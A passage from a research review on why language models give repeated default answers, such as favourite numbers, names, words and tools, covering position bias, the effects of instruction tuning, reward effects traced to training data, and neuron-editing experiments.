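| Average in Alonso's data | 75.8% | 40.7% | 58.3% | 67.5% |

With only the original order, Alonso would have found A winning 75.8% of the time and could not have told whether position or wording was responsible. Testing both orders showed a position bias of 17.5 points above an even split and a smaller advantage of 8.3 points for the A words. The last two columns are both necessary because, across the two orders, a model that always takes the first option and a model that chooses at random both select A half the time. They differ only in how often they choose the first option.

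The models strongly preferred some words, which those averages don't show. They chose "sweet" over "bitter" in 90.6% of replies across the two orders. Even if they chose it every time it came first, they must have chosen it about 81% of the time when it came second. They chose "smooth" over "rough" and "quiet" over "loud" by similar margins. By contrast, LFM2-24B-A2B, a small model from Liquid AI, chose the first option in 82.4% of its replies and had almost no consistent word choices.

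Alonso then put a short, loosely related sentence before the same choice. After a sentence about black coffee, the share choosing "bitter" rose from 10.1% to 99.8%. A sentence about a bakery case lowered the share choosing "sweet" from 90.3% to 38.3%, although Alonso had expected it to favour "sweet". A default that survives a change of order can therefore still change when one loosely related sentence is added. Figures for single models are less precise than these totals, partly because several companies may run the same open model. How often one such model chose the first option varied by up to about eight percentage points between companies.

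Another way to isolate position is to remove the options' content. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 random-choice tasks, half of them with pictures, and gave each one to seven models 50 times. In one task, options A, B, C and D were all empty, and most of the models favoured C.

Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the label itself, but C is also the third of four options, so a model that tends to choose the third option would do the same. Listing the labels as C, A, D, B would distinguish these explanations. The same problem affects their test with the labels α, β, γ and δ. On the same task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose γ 86% of the time and Grok 4 Fast chose it 72% of the time. The researchers suggest this is because γ is common in scientific writing, but γ would also be third if the letters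 were in their usual order.

The models' choices also changed with the language of the prompt. When asked to simulate a coin toss, GPT 5.1 answered heads 84% of the time in English but 54% in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always answered tails in English, Chinese and Spanish, but nearly always heads in French. A preference for one side of a coin should not depend on the language, so these defaults seem to be tied to the particular words of a prompt.

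Other tasks in the set were not neutral. In one, an option carried the label "Recommended", and every model converged on it. In another, the prompt asked for the name of the animal in a drawing of a cat with the word "DOG" written across it. Zheng and colleagues' overall scores combine these tasks with the ones that had empty options, so a low score doesn't always mean a model had a default among equal options.

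### Names

In *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!*, an informal test, Smith asked five Claude models for a random male first name in JSON. Claude Opus 4.5 answered "Marcus" 100 times out of 100. Adding 32 new random characters to each request made no difference, and the model answered "Marcus" 111 more times.

Asking for variety sometimes had the opposite effect. When Smith asked for a female name, Claude Sonnet 4.5 most often answered "Emma" but gave many other names. Smith then told it to imagine all the female names in history as "a flat, uniform distribution" and to choose one at random. It answered "Amara" all 105 times. The longer request replaced a weak default with a nearly certain one, much as asking for an unusual fruit produced durian.

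Models also repeat names when naming characters is only a small part of the task. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German from 20 models, counting some variants of the same model separately. Each story had to include five pictured objects in a fixed order. Without instructions about names, a model typically gave its most common name to more than a fifth of the characters it named. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most common names in every language.

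Popularity among real parents doesn't explain this. In the English, Spanish and German stories, none of the five most frequent names was among the five most popular in the country's birth or population records. In French, Leo was the most common name in both the stories and the records, but it made up 16.6% of the characters and only 0.7% of births. The pattern may come from a small part of the training data, since *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) links one model's recurring lighthouse keepers to about 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in its later training.

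Mozo Quesada and colleagues also gave each model a list of its own 20 most frequent names and told it not to use them. The favourite name's share fell to 8% on average, but new favourites appeared. Google's Gemma 3 27B, which had favoured Tiber, named 44 characters Hemlock. In the English stories, the share of names found in American birth records fell from 52% to 20%, because the models began to invent names. Blocking one default mainly led to another, as it did with the model that moved from 42 to 37 when told not to pick 42.

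The stories suggest that models repeat themselves even when they aren't asked for something random. But names are less clearly interchangeable in a story than in a request for a random name. Elara may suit a fairy tale about a lighthouse better than Kevin does, and the models may have been choosing names to fit the kind of story they were writing.

### Choosing a tool

A software agent often has several tools that could do the same job, such as rival weather services. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) assembled ten groups of five such tools. For each group, they wrote 100 queries that any of the five tools could answer. They gave each query to each of seven models five times, rotating the list so that every tool came first once. This extends the order swap from two options to five.

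They measured two departures from an even split, one across the tools themselves and one across places in the list. Each is a total variation distance, which is the share of choices that would have to move to make the split even:

$$\delta=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left|P_i-\frac15\right|$$

Here $P_i$ is the share of choices that went to tool $i$ or place $i$. With five options, $\delta$ ranges from 0 when the choices are evenly split to 0.8 when they are all the same. The table gives results for five of the models, followed by two imaginary ones.

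| Model | Across tools | Across places | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Always takes the first tool listed | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Always takes the same tool | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |

Blankenstein and colleagues interpret the average as the share of choices that would have to change for the selection to be fair, which they put at 30–40%. The last two rows show that this understates the problem. A model that always took the first tool would average only 0.4, although 80% of its choices would have to change. The two separate columns are more informative, showing that DeepSeek's model chose mostly by a tool's place in the list, which a developer can fix by shuffling the tools, while Qwen3 235B chose more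 by the tool itself.

The tools were equal in the sense that each could answer the query, but the models couldn't know this for certain. They saw each tool's name, description and list of inputs, which differed between tools. The best predictor of a tool's popularity was how closely its description matched the query. If a user asks whether it will rain tomorrow and only one description mentions rain, it is sensible to choose that tool, even if all five would have given the right forecast. A test of default preferences alone would need tools with identical descriptions.

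Differences in the tools' descriptions may also explain why five of the seven models tended to favour the same tools. Among the tools that convert addresses to coordinates, all six models in one comparison mostly chose the same one. Position mattered most in groups where no tool stood out, as expected if models choose by position when the descriptions give them no reason to prefer one tool.

### Choosing a language or a library

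Programmers who ask a model for code often let it choose the programming language or ready-made code libraries. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, studied both choices in eight models, all now several generations old.

To study library choice, Twist and colleagues used 525 Python tasks whose descriptions didn't mention the library in the reference solution. All eight models relied most on the same three libraries, NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib. NumPy, which handles numerical calculations, appeared in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it. It may still have suited those tasks, because a reference solution is only one way to solve a problem. The prompt also told the models to use an external library, but similar patterns appeared when the researchers relaxed that instruction.

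For programming languages, the researchers deliberately made the options unequal by describing five projects that need speed or close control of memory, such as a low-latency trading platform. They asked each model to write the initial code 100 times. Experienced programmers would normally choose a language like C++ or Rust for such work, but the models used Python in 58% of cases and never used Rust.

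A default that persists when the request favours another option is more than a way of breaking ties, but it may not be a preference. Twist and colleagues also asked the models to rank the best languages and libraries for the same projects, and the rankings were a poor guide to what the models used. If a model ranks another language above Python and then writes Python anyway, its code looks more like habit than the result of that ranking. But the ranking may be the less reliable of the two, since it has no consequences. To find out whether Python is a preference, a tester would have to vary what the model gives up by using it, and none of these surveys did so.

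### What the agreement between models suggests

Accidents of individual training runs are unlikely to explain defaults that so many models share, since separate accidents would have led some models to choose oak and others maple. An accident could still explain a default that only one model has, such as Claude Fable 5's choice of cerulean.

The census is evidence against the simplest explanation based on training text, that models repeat the most common words. Parikh checked how often each answer occurs in large collections of text. The models' favourite was the most frequent of the words they gave in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is more common in text than "carrot", but made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words the models picked. If the models had chosen among those answers in proportion to frequency, the top answer would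 have averaged 12% instead of 63%. Alonso found much the same with word pairs, where models chose the more frequent word only 19 times out of 30.

These checks don't rule out the training text as the source. "Serendipity" may be common after a request to pick a word even though it is rare in general, and word counts over whole collections of text can't show this. Raters with a typicality bias, or training on text written by other models, could also lead different companies' models to the same familiar answers. The 105 models in the census had finished their training, so their answers can't show when a default appeared. To find out, Parikh separately tested a few open models at successive stages of training.

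## Comparing models before and after instruction tuning

Some developers publish a base model as well as the assistant they made from it, and a few also publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved between stages of training. Asking each version the same question shows roughly when a default appeared. If the base model already has the default, it probably comes from the text that model learned to predict. If the default appears only later, the tuning must have contributed to it.

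### Calculating the probability of every number

Ansari compared 15 base models with their tuned versions, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Earlier studies asked for a number about a hundred times and counted the replies. That is too few to distinguish a number with a probability of 0.001 from one with 0.005, since neither would usually turn up. With open weights, a program can calculate the probabilities instead. For each integer $n$, Ansari adds up the spellings $v$ of that number, such as "17" with and without a space in front:

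$$P(n)=\sum_{v}\Bigl[\prod_i P(v_i\mid\text{prompt},v_{<i})\Bigr]\,P(\text{stop}\mid\text{prompt},v)$$

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of each token in its spelling and the probability that the reply then ends. Suppose a model writes numbers one digit at a time. It starts with 1 with probability 0.6, and after that 1 it writes 7 with probability 0.8 and stops with probability 0.05. If it always stops after 17, it answers 17 with probability 0.48 and 1 with probability 0.03. Without the stop probability, 1 would score 0.60 and appear to be the most likely answer, because every reply of 17 would also count as a reply of 1.

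The probabilities of all the valid integers usually add up to less than 1, because the model may begin with "Sure" or write a sentence. Ansari excludes a model from the comparison if bare numbers make up less than 10% of its probability, and otherwise rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Without this cutoff, the base version of Mistral-7B would have looked like the most even model, even though only 2.7% of its probability was on bare numbers.

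Ansari checked the calculation against 5,000 sampled replies from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The model's most frequent choice, 15, made up 58.7% of the valid replies, close to the calculated 57.9%. The check covered only one model and one prompt format.

The main result for each model is its total variation distance from an even spread, the measure that Blankenstein and colleagues applied to tools. For the numbers 1 to 30, the distance is 0 for an even spread and 0.967 for a model that always gives the same number.

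### What tuning does to number choice

All 15 models moved further from an even spread after tuning. The table shows seven of them, for the range 1 to 30.

| Model | Distance, base | Distance, tuned | Favourite, base | Favourite, tuned | Probability of 17, base | Probability of 17, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 | 0.031 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.475 | 0.924 | 17 | 17 | 0.199 | 0.957 |
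| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 | 0.038 | 0.190 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 | 0.041 | 0.074 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 | 0.178 | 0.000 |
| gemma-3-1b | 0.178 | 0.964 | 30 | 15 | 0.026 | 0.000 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 | 0.057 | 0.070 |

Decoding doesn't explain the concentration. At temperature 1, a common rule that discards the least likely tokens typically added only 0.035 to these distances.

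Tuning concentrated the models' choices on fewer numbers but did not make 17 a common favourite. The probability of 17 rose in ten of the 15 pairs and fell in the other five, and only three tuned models kept their base model's favourite. This is evidence that tuned models do not simply inherit their defaults from their base models. A KL penalty with a reward that favours no option would preserve the base model's ranking, and raters' preference for familiar text would widen the gaps between its more and less probable options. Neither could explain why Qwen3-1.7B's favourite changed from 17, the clear favourite of its base model, to 15.

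Chance explains some of this, but not all. The eight Qwen models in the study all come from one developer, yet their tuned versions have five different favourites (14, 15, 17, 23 and 25). However, if all 15 tuned models in the study had drawn a favourite at random from thirty numbers, they would have about twelve different favourites, and they have only those five.

The tuned models are much more alike in which numbers they leave out. Base models gave multiples of 10, excluding the endpoints (1 and the top number), about as often as uniform random choice would. Tuned models gave them 12% as often as random choice would when the range ended at 20, 6% as often when it ended at 30, and almost never when it ended at 100. Base models already gave the endpoints only 30–60% as often as the average number in between, and tuned models almost never gave them.

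Endpoint avoidance seems to come from the pretraining text and grow stronger with tuning, while round-number avoidance seems to appear only with tuning. Tuning could produce both changes if it implicitly rewarded numbers that look random, or if it used example answers written by people who avoid endpoints and round numbers. Chance or details of each developer's training could then determine which of the remaining numbers a model favors. Confirming this would require tuning several copies of each model with different random seeds.

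Ansari notes that round-number avoidance isn't part of Kubovy and Psotka's account of why people say 7. This is weak evidence that people don't avoid round numbers, since most of the ranges Kubovy and Psotka used had no round number except at the lower end.

The evidence that tuned models inherit their favourite numbers from base models is stronger for short ranges. Ansari ran most of the tuned models in two chat formats, which gives 33 results for each range. When the range was 1 to 10, 7 was the favourite in 28 of the 33 tuned results and in 11 of the 16 base models. When the range extended above 10, no number was the favourite in more than 42% of the tuned results. For 1 to 100, the most common favourite was 50 among base models and 42 among tuned ones.

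The base and tuned models got different prompts. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so Ansari gave them two worked examples before the question. One asked for a number from 1 to 7, with the answer 4, and the other asked for a number from 1 to 12, with the answer 9. The tuned models got an instruction in chat format, with "Answer:" already written at the start of their reply. Both prompts force the number to come next, so a model's tendency to start with a remark doesn't distort the comparison.

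The examples could still have influenced the base models, because they show two different answers, neither of them round or at an endpoint. Changing only the chat format gave Qwen3-1.7B a different favourite, so some of the changes in favourite may come from the prompt rather than tuning. The prompt seems less likely to explain a change as large as gemma-3-4b's, but only a test with a constant prompt can rule that out.

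### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee tested the effect of instruction tuning by subtracting a base model's weights from those of its tuned version and adding different multiples of the difference to the base model. They asked each resulting model to draw from a distribution stated in the prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average distance from the stated distributions was 0.198 with none of the difference added, 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 1.25 times as much. OLMo-2 followed the same pattern. Since the prompt never changed, the change in weights must have caused the increase.

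More training doesn't always have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained from the same base model on trillions more tokens without instructions, did slightly better than that base model. Reward training isn't necessary for the effect either. Mistral-7B's average distance rose from 0.20 to 0.45, though its developer describes its tuning as supervised fine-tuning only, meaning training on example answers. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception to the general decline on one of the five tasks. It got better at the task of drawing A 70% of the time and B 30%, with its distance falling from 0.15 to 0.02.

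Jang and colleagues gave a similar 70–30 task to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which output A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to state the distribution instead, it gave 0.70 and 0.30. Across five tasks, the average distance was at least 0.43 for each of eight ways of asking for a single draw. Asking for a list of examples or a set of probabilities reduced the distance to 0.03.

This contrast is less impressive than it looks because the prompt stated the distribution, so the model only had to repeat it. Jang and colleagues ran a harder test with 100 questions from American opinion surveys, where GPT-4o had to supply the distribution itself. When it answered each question in the role of 100 different people, its answers were 0.46 away from the real ones. When it described the likely spread of answers in one reply, the distance fell to 0.22.

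A model can therefore have a near-certain default and still have usable information about the other answers. Even if gemma-3-4b-it always answers 17 when it has to give one number, it might not describe 17 as a better answer, or even as the answer most people would give.

Training to give the best single answer could explain some of these defaults. Suppose a grader drew A 70% of the time and B the rest, and rewarded correct guesses. A model that always said A would be right 70% of the time, while one that varied its guesses in the same proportions would be right only 58% of the time. This would count as a hidden reward, since the grader would reward repetition when the task is to vary the answers. But such training can't explain why GPT-4o answered heads to 85% of requests for a fair coin flip, because neither side is a better guess.

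### Which stage of tuning matters

After supervised fine-tuning, developers often add preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning usually comes last.

Parikh asked checkpoints from several open models the census's 96 one-word questions, 20 times each, and scored the answers by their surprisal among the 105 finished models. A fall in surprisal means the answers became more conventional. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) instead measured how much 16 replies to the same prompt differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. They followed the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3 7B through separate lines of training from the same base model. The table shows these results alongside the distances Jang and colleagues found for OLMo-2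 7B.

| Measure and model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from a stated distribution, OLMo-2 7B | 0.236 | 0.321 | 0.411 | 0.442 |
| Surprisal of one-word answers, OLMo 3.1 32B | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| Surprisal of one-word answers, Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |
| Variety in meaning, OLMo 3 7B Think | 100% | 38% | 34% | 38% |
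| Variety in meaning, OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 100% | 62% | 39% | 34% |

In Parikh's data, supervised fine-tuning shifted answers towards common ones more than any other training stage in every model with intermediate checkpoints. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the most common one rose from 23% to 54% at that stage. Part of the rise comes from the model learning to answer the question, since a base model asked to name a tree may produce something else.

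To separate the two, Parikh compared only the probabilities of the most popular answers, about six per category. Each base model already ranked the finished models' favourite first in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the figure was 68% both before and after supervised fine-tuning, but the favourite's share of the probability among those answers rose from 0.44 to 0.58. So in most categories the base models already favoured the same answer, such as "oak", and tuning increased its lead. This is the clearest evidence in these comparisons that finished models inherit their favourites from base models.

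Weak preferences in base models also help to explain why tuned models so often have a different favourite number. The base version of OLMo-2-7B, for example, favoured 19 only slightly, and a small change during tuning can reverse a preference that weak. Reversing a strong preference, such as Qwen3-1.7B's for 17, would take a larger change.

Karouzos and colleagues found that the stage responsible for the loss of variety depends on the training data. The Think line was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by just two other models, and lost 62% of its variety at that stage. The Instruct line learned from a wider range of sources and lost more of its variety during preference optimisation. It also began supervised fine-tuning from the Think checkpoint, which had already narrowed, so fine-tuning restored some variety. A third line, which received only reinforcement learning,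 kept 93% of the base model's variety.

That last figure suggests the self-reinforcement of leading answers isn't the main cause of the general narrowing. It can still matter for particular tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Instruct line's reinforcement learning removed variety equal to 37% of the base model's total. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the reward concentrating probability on the leading correct method, which theory predicts.

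Instruction tuning reduces the variety of a model's answers partly by removing wrong ones. For some tasks, Karouzos and colleagues measured the narrowing among correct replies alone. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, 38% of the narrowing remained among correct programs. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained. Only the narrowing among correct replies is relevant to defaults between equally good options.

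The effect of tuning may also depend on the length of the replies. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) finds that replies from different models continue to converge in meaning during preference optimisation in OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whereas Tülu's one-word answers moved slightly away from the common ones at that stage. The paper compares only the tuned checkpoints directly, because its base models needed worked examples in the prompt, so its results don't show how much of the convergence came earlier.

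### Fine-tuning that restores variety

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to narrow a model's answers. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured variety by the chance that two independent replies to the same prompt match:

$$C(p)=\sum_a p(a)^2$$

The measure is 1/30 for answers spread evenly over thirty numbers and 1 for a model that always answers 17. Dividing the model's figure by the figure for people gives a ratio. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means the model's answers are more varied than people's.

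Researchers further trained four small assistant models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the models began with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After more than about 3,000 example answers, the typical ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model and survey. On programming problems, two Qwen models initially wrote more varied programs than human programmers did, and two Gemma models wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning on the human programs moved all four towards the human level of variety.

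Fine-tuning on a small set of examples could move a model further from the human level. Qwen3.5-2B started closest to that level on the surveys, but early fine-tuning raised its ratio to 2.22 on one of them before it fell again. Skobelev and colleagues' theory shows how chance can cause this. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, but a small sample happens to lean one way. Half of the models trained on such samples might give the first answer 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. Their average is an even split, yet two replies from the same model match 68% of the time instead of 50%. Each model has picked up an accidental default from its sample of examples, without any reward.

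This result is compatible with Ansari's because the training data differed. Skobelev and colleagues used many people's answers to the same question, so the examples contained the variety they wanted the model to learn. An ordinary assistant's training examples may lack that variety, especially if they come from only one or two other models. Supervised fine-tuning alone therefore doesn't explain the narrowing that Ansari found.

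### Tracing a default to training data

Knowing the stage at which a default appears doesn't explain what caused it. Ansari suggests that tuning data may carry human habits of number choice, but didn't test this, saying that such data isn't public for any model in the study. However, *Represented but misread* (2026) lists OLMo 2 7B, the model in Ansari's OLMo pair, among models whose training data are known. Researchers could therefore search its tuning data for requests for a number and see whether 17 was a common reply.

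Parikh made a similar search for "serendipity". The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never gave that word in 199 replies to "Pick a word", but the model gave it in 27 of 198 replies (14%) after supervised fine-tuning. Later training stages reduced that share to 2%. The word appeared in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. Some of those 395 included an imaginary tool that returned random words, and it returned "serendipity" most often, 21 times. This suggests the model learned the word from its fine-tuning examples, although Parikh didn't retrain it without them. Two smaller models didn't produce the word at any stage, so the examples may not be enough on their own.

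In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno collected 20,000 stories from four models, using requests as plain as "Write a story." A lighthouse appeared in 51% of the stories and the name Elias in 26%. They then searched the training data of one of the models, OLMo 3. Elias occurred 4 times per million words in fiction from the web, 53 in the stories used for tuning, and 2,428 in the generated stories.

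Hamilton and Mimno link the pattern to 3,053 tuning stories that each contained at least one of eleven typical words. These include "baker" and "mayor" as well as "Elias" and "lighthouse", so fewer than 3,053 stories can have featured Elias or a lighthouse. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this link an "end-to-end attribution", which overstates the evidence. Hamilton and Mimno themselves conclude that frequency in the data doesn't explain the pattern, and they did not retrain the model without those stories.

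The low overall frequency doesn't rule out inheritance. Many of the tuning stories were fan fiction about existing characters, and a model would learn little from these about how to answer a request for any story at all. Elias may have been much more common in replies to such requests.

A hidden reward is also possible. The typical words appeared in 3% of the supervised fine-tuning stories, 8% of the preference optimisation stories and 11% of the reinforcement learning stories. But Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred reply in each pair. Comparing it with the rejected one would have shown whether the preferences favoured Elias. They speculate instead that training steered the model away from copyrighted characters and adult content, leaving the lighthouse keepers as a safe alternative.

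### Tracing a default to a reward

In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traces an unintended habit of ChatGPT to its source. After the release of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's replies rose by 175%, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI later noticed that replies to users who had chosen a personality called Nerdy made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of the word, or about 78 times as many per reply as elsewhere.

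The prompt for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which could have explained some of the difference. OpenAI looked for another cause by comparing training replies to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward designed to encourage the personality scored replies with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. A user who asks for an explanation has no reason to prefer one that mentions goblins, so the replies could meet the request equally well but earn different rewards. This is the strongest evidence here for a hidden reward, because OpenAI examined the scores directly instead of inferring them from the model's replies.

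OpenAI gave this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. The company suggests that later training reinforced the habit, because some of the model's own replies became examples for supervised fine-tuning. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. If that explanation is right, a habit that began with a reward in one model could pass to the next through the fine-tuning data.

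OpenAI doesn't say how large the difference in reward was, or report an experiment in which it trained the same model with and without that reward. It removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality.

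## Changing a default by editing a model's internal activity

Comparing checkpoints can show when a default appeared, but not which part of the finished model produces it. Researchers can investigate that by changing a number inside the network while it is answering and seeing whether the answer changes. Huang and Liu did this in three small Qwen3 models and found a single neuron in each that could make 17 the usual answer in a range where it had been uncommon.

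### What a neuron contributes

Current language models are transformers, a kind of network that keeps a long list of numbers, called a vector, for each token. Each layer adds to this vector twice, first with an attention step that brings in information from earlier tokens, and then with a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. After the last layer, the vector determines the logits.

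Each neuron computes a single number from the current vector, called its activation $z$, and multiplies it by a fixed list of weights $v$. The MLP adds up these products:

$$\text{MLP output}=\sum_k z_k v_k$$

After training, $v$ stays fixed, but $z$ changes with the prompt. Setting one activation to zero removes that neuron's term from the sum without changing the weights. Later layers then receive a slightly different vector, so their outputs may also change.

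A model has far too many neurons to test each one thoroughly, so Huang and Liu first narrowed the search. They took twelve wordings of a request for a number from 1 to 30 and compared each with the same request for a different range, such as 1 to 40. For each neuron in the last quarter of the layers, they measured how much its activation differed between the two requests and multiplied that difference by an estimate of the neuron's influence on the answer. They estimated influence in two ways. One used how strongly the neuron's weights directly favoured one first digit over another. The other used the gradient, which is the rate at which the odds of 17 against the rival answer change as the activation changes slightly.

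They then zeroed each of the twenty best candidate neurons. They kept a neuron only if this left the model's overall favourites unchanged for the ranges 1 to 10, 1 to 30 and 1 to 100. From these, they chose the neuron whose zeroing most increased the probability of 17 for the range 1 to 40. In Qwen3-4B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 35, this was neuron 8172 in layer 29, which had already stood out in earlier exploration.

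### Making 17 the answer in another range

A neuron chosen for its effect on some prompts will look effective on those prompts, so Huang and Liu wrote twenty new wordings of the request for a number from 1 to 40. For each wording, they sampled 32 replies that met their format rules.

| Model | Wordings used | Share of 17, unedited | Share of 17, neuron at zero | Largest rise in probability from a random neuron |
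|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 17 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.001 |

The last column shows the results of zeroing 100 random neurons whose weights had a similar overall size. This control is weaker than it looks, because it matched the neurons' weights but not their activations. Zeroing a neuron whose activation was already close to zero would have changed almost nothing.

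In Huang and Liu's interpretation, the chosen neuron affects the first digit and doesn't represent 17 itself. Its negative activation favours 2 and 3 over 1 as the first digit. Zeroing the neuron removes that effect, so 1 becomes more likely, and the rest of the network favours 17 among the numbers that begin with 1. In two examples from Qwen3-4B, zeroing the neuron changed the reply from 23 to 17.

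The selection rule required 17 to remain the model's favourite for 1 to 30 when the neuron was switched off. The neuron therefore can't be necessary for that default, which prompted the study, though it can extend the default to another range.

### An influence that lasts beyond one token

In one prompt, a smaller edit changed the answer within the original range. Qwen3-4B had answered 17 to "Pick one integer in the inclusive interval [1, 30]." Raising the neuron's activation from −9.86 to −8.04, just before the number began, lowered the probability of 17 from 0.596 to 0.492 and raised that of 15 from 0.404 to 0.507, so the answer under greedy decoding became 15.

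Both answers begin with 1, so the visible text was the same in the edited and unedited runs when the model chose the second digit. Huang and Liu had also removed their edit to the neuron before the model processed the 1. Even so, the log-odds of 7 against 5 were +0.390 in the unedited run and −0.030 in the edited one.

The difference remained in the cache, where a transformer stores vectors from earlier positions for attention to use later. Each position has keys, which help determine how much weight it gets, and values, which carry the information. When Huang and Liu swapped all the affected cache entries between the runs, each run produced the other's continuation exactly. Since the runs differed in nothing else, a correct swap had to produce this result, so it only confirmed that the swaps worked. Swapping only the entries for layers 32 and 33 moved the log-odds about 68% of the way to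 the other run's value.

That partial swap restored 17 in the edited run but did not produce 15 in the unedited one. It moved both runs by about the same amount, but the edited run started only 0.03 nats from the point where the answer changes, while the unedited run started 0.39 nats from it. Counting changed answers without measuring the size of the shifts would have made the cache entries seem important in only one direction.

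The effect then spreads across multiple attention heads, components that read from the cache. Huang and Liu could restore 17 by giving one head the output it would have had with unedited values in those layers. Doing the same for the other 31 heads in its layer together also restored 17. The single head and the other 31 had nearly equal immediate effects towards 7, at 0.022 and 0.023 nats, but their final effects were 0.153 and 0.034. Holding the last two MLP outputs fixed almost eliminated this difference, so later neurons had amplified the single head's effect more.

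The experiment shows that the same printed digit can come with different internal states, and that these states affect what follows. It doesn't show that the network had already represented the whole number 17 when it wrote the 1. *What's the plan?* (2026) gives more direct evidence of planning ahead. It reports that steering models towards a particular noun as the answer to a question also changes whether they write "a" or "an" before it.

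### How little of the default this explains

Huang and Liu chose the 17-to-15 prompt because it was the only one of their eighteen in which any measured edit changed the favourite. The odds between 17 and 15 were unusually close in that prompt. In the typical prompt, the more likely of the two was favoured by almost 400 million to one. On another wording, a slightly larger edit reduced the log-odds of 7 against 5 from 10.93 to 10.57, and the answer stayed 17.

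They later wrote twelve new wordings and planned to edit only those to which the model naturally answered 17. The model gave a number within the length limit for nine of them, but only one of those numbers was 17, while five were 15. For the one wording that produced 17, the edit again changed the odds but not the answer. These counts are rough because they rely on one greedy reply per wording, but here too the default varied with phrasing. It also varied with format. On six other questions, adding an empty block where the model's reasoning would normally go raised the average probability of 17 from 0.28 to 0.85.

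The method also failed on Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, where no single neuron met the criterion. All the successes come from three related models with at most 8 billion parameters. Larger models may spread the same influence over more neurons, but two failures aren't enough to show that.

Huang and Liu also tested whether the neuron accounts for differences in answers that arise without editing. They swapped its activation between a prompt requesting any number and one requesting equal probabilities, then scored how far the answers moved towards those of the other prompt, with 0 for no progress and 1 for a complete match. The scores were 0.009, 0.017 and 0.001 in the three models. In a separate comparison, between ordinary requests and requests for a random number, replacing the whole vector at that layer scored 0.42 and 0.35 in the two models tested, while replacing only the neuron's activation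 scored slightly below zero.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, explain how strong control can coexist with such weak transfer. They distinguish the claim that changing an internal feature changes behaviour from the claim that the model uses the feature without intervention. For example, a feature in Gemma 2 2B-IT responds to unfamiliar names. Raising it far above its natural range makes the model decline to answer questions, but changing it within that range has little effect. A large push can activate parts of the network that ordinarily have little to do with the behaviour.

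The 17-to-15 edit was only a quarter of the typical change in the neuron's activation when the range went from 1–30 to 1–35, so it was not extreme in that way. The neuron's weak transfer between instructions has other causes. Its activation often differed little between them, and its effects on different prompts partly cancelled out. Huang and Liu leave open where the preference for 17 comes from and what sets this neuron's activation.

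### Steering choices that have no correct answer

Steering usually means adding a direction, a fixed pattern across many numbers, to a model's internal vectors. Baroni, Ayonrinde and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Coarsely Modulate Entropy Under Instruction*, gave open models two-option questions with no correct answer and told them to be as certain or as uncertain as possible. Several models shifted as instructed. The researchers then found a direction that changed the entropy of the choice without such an instruction.

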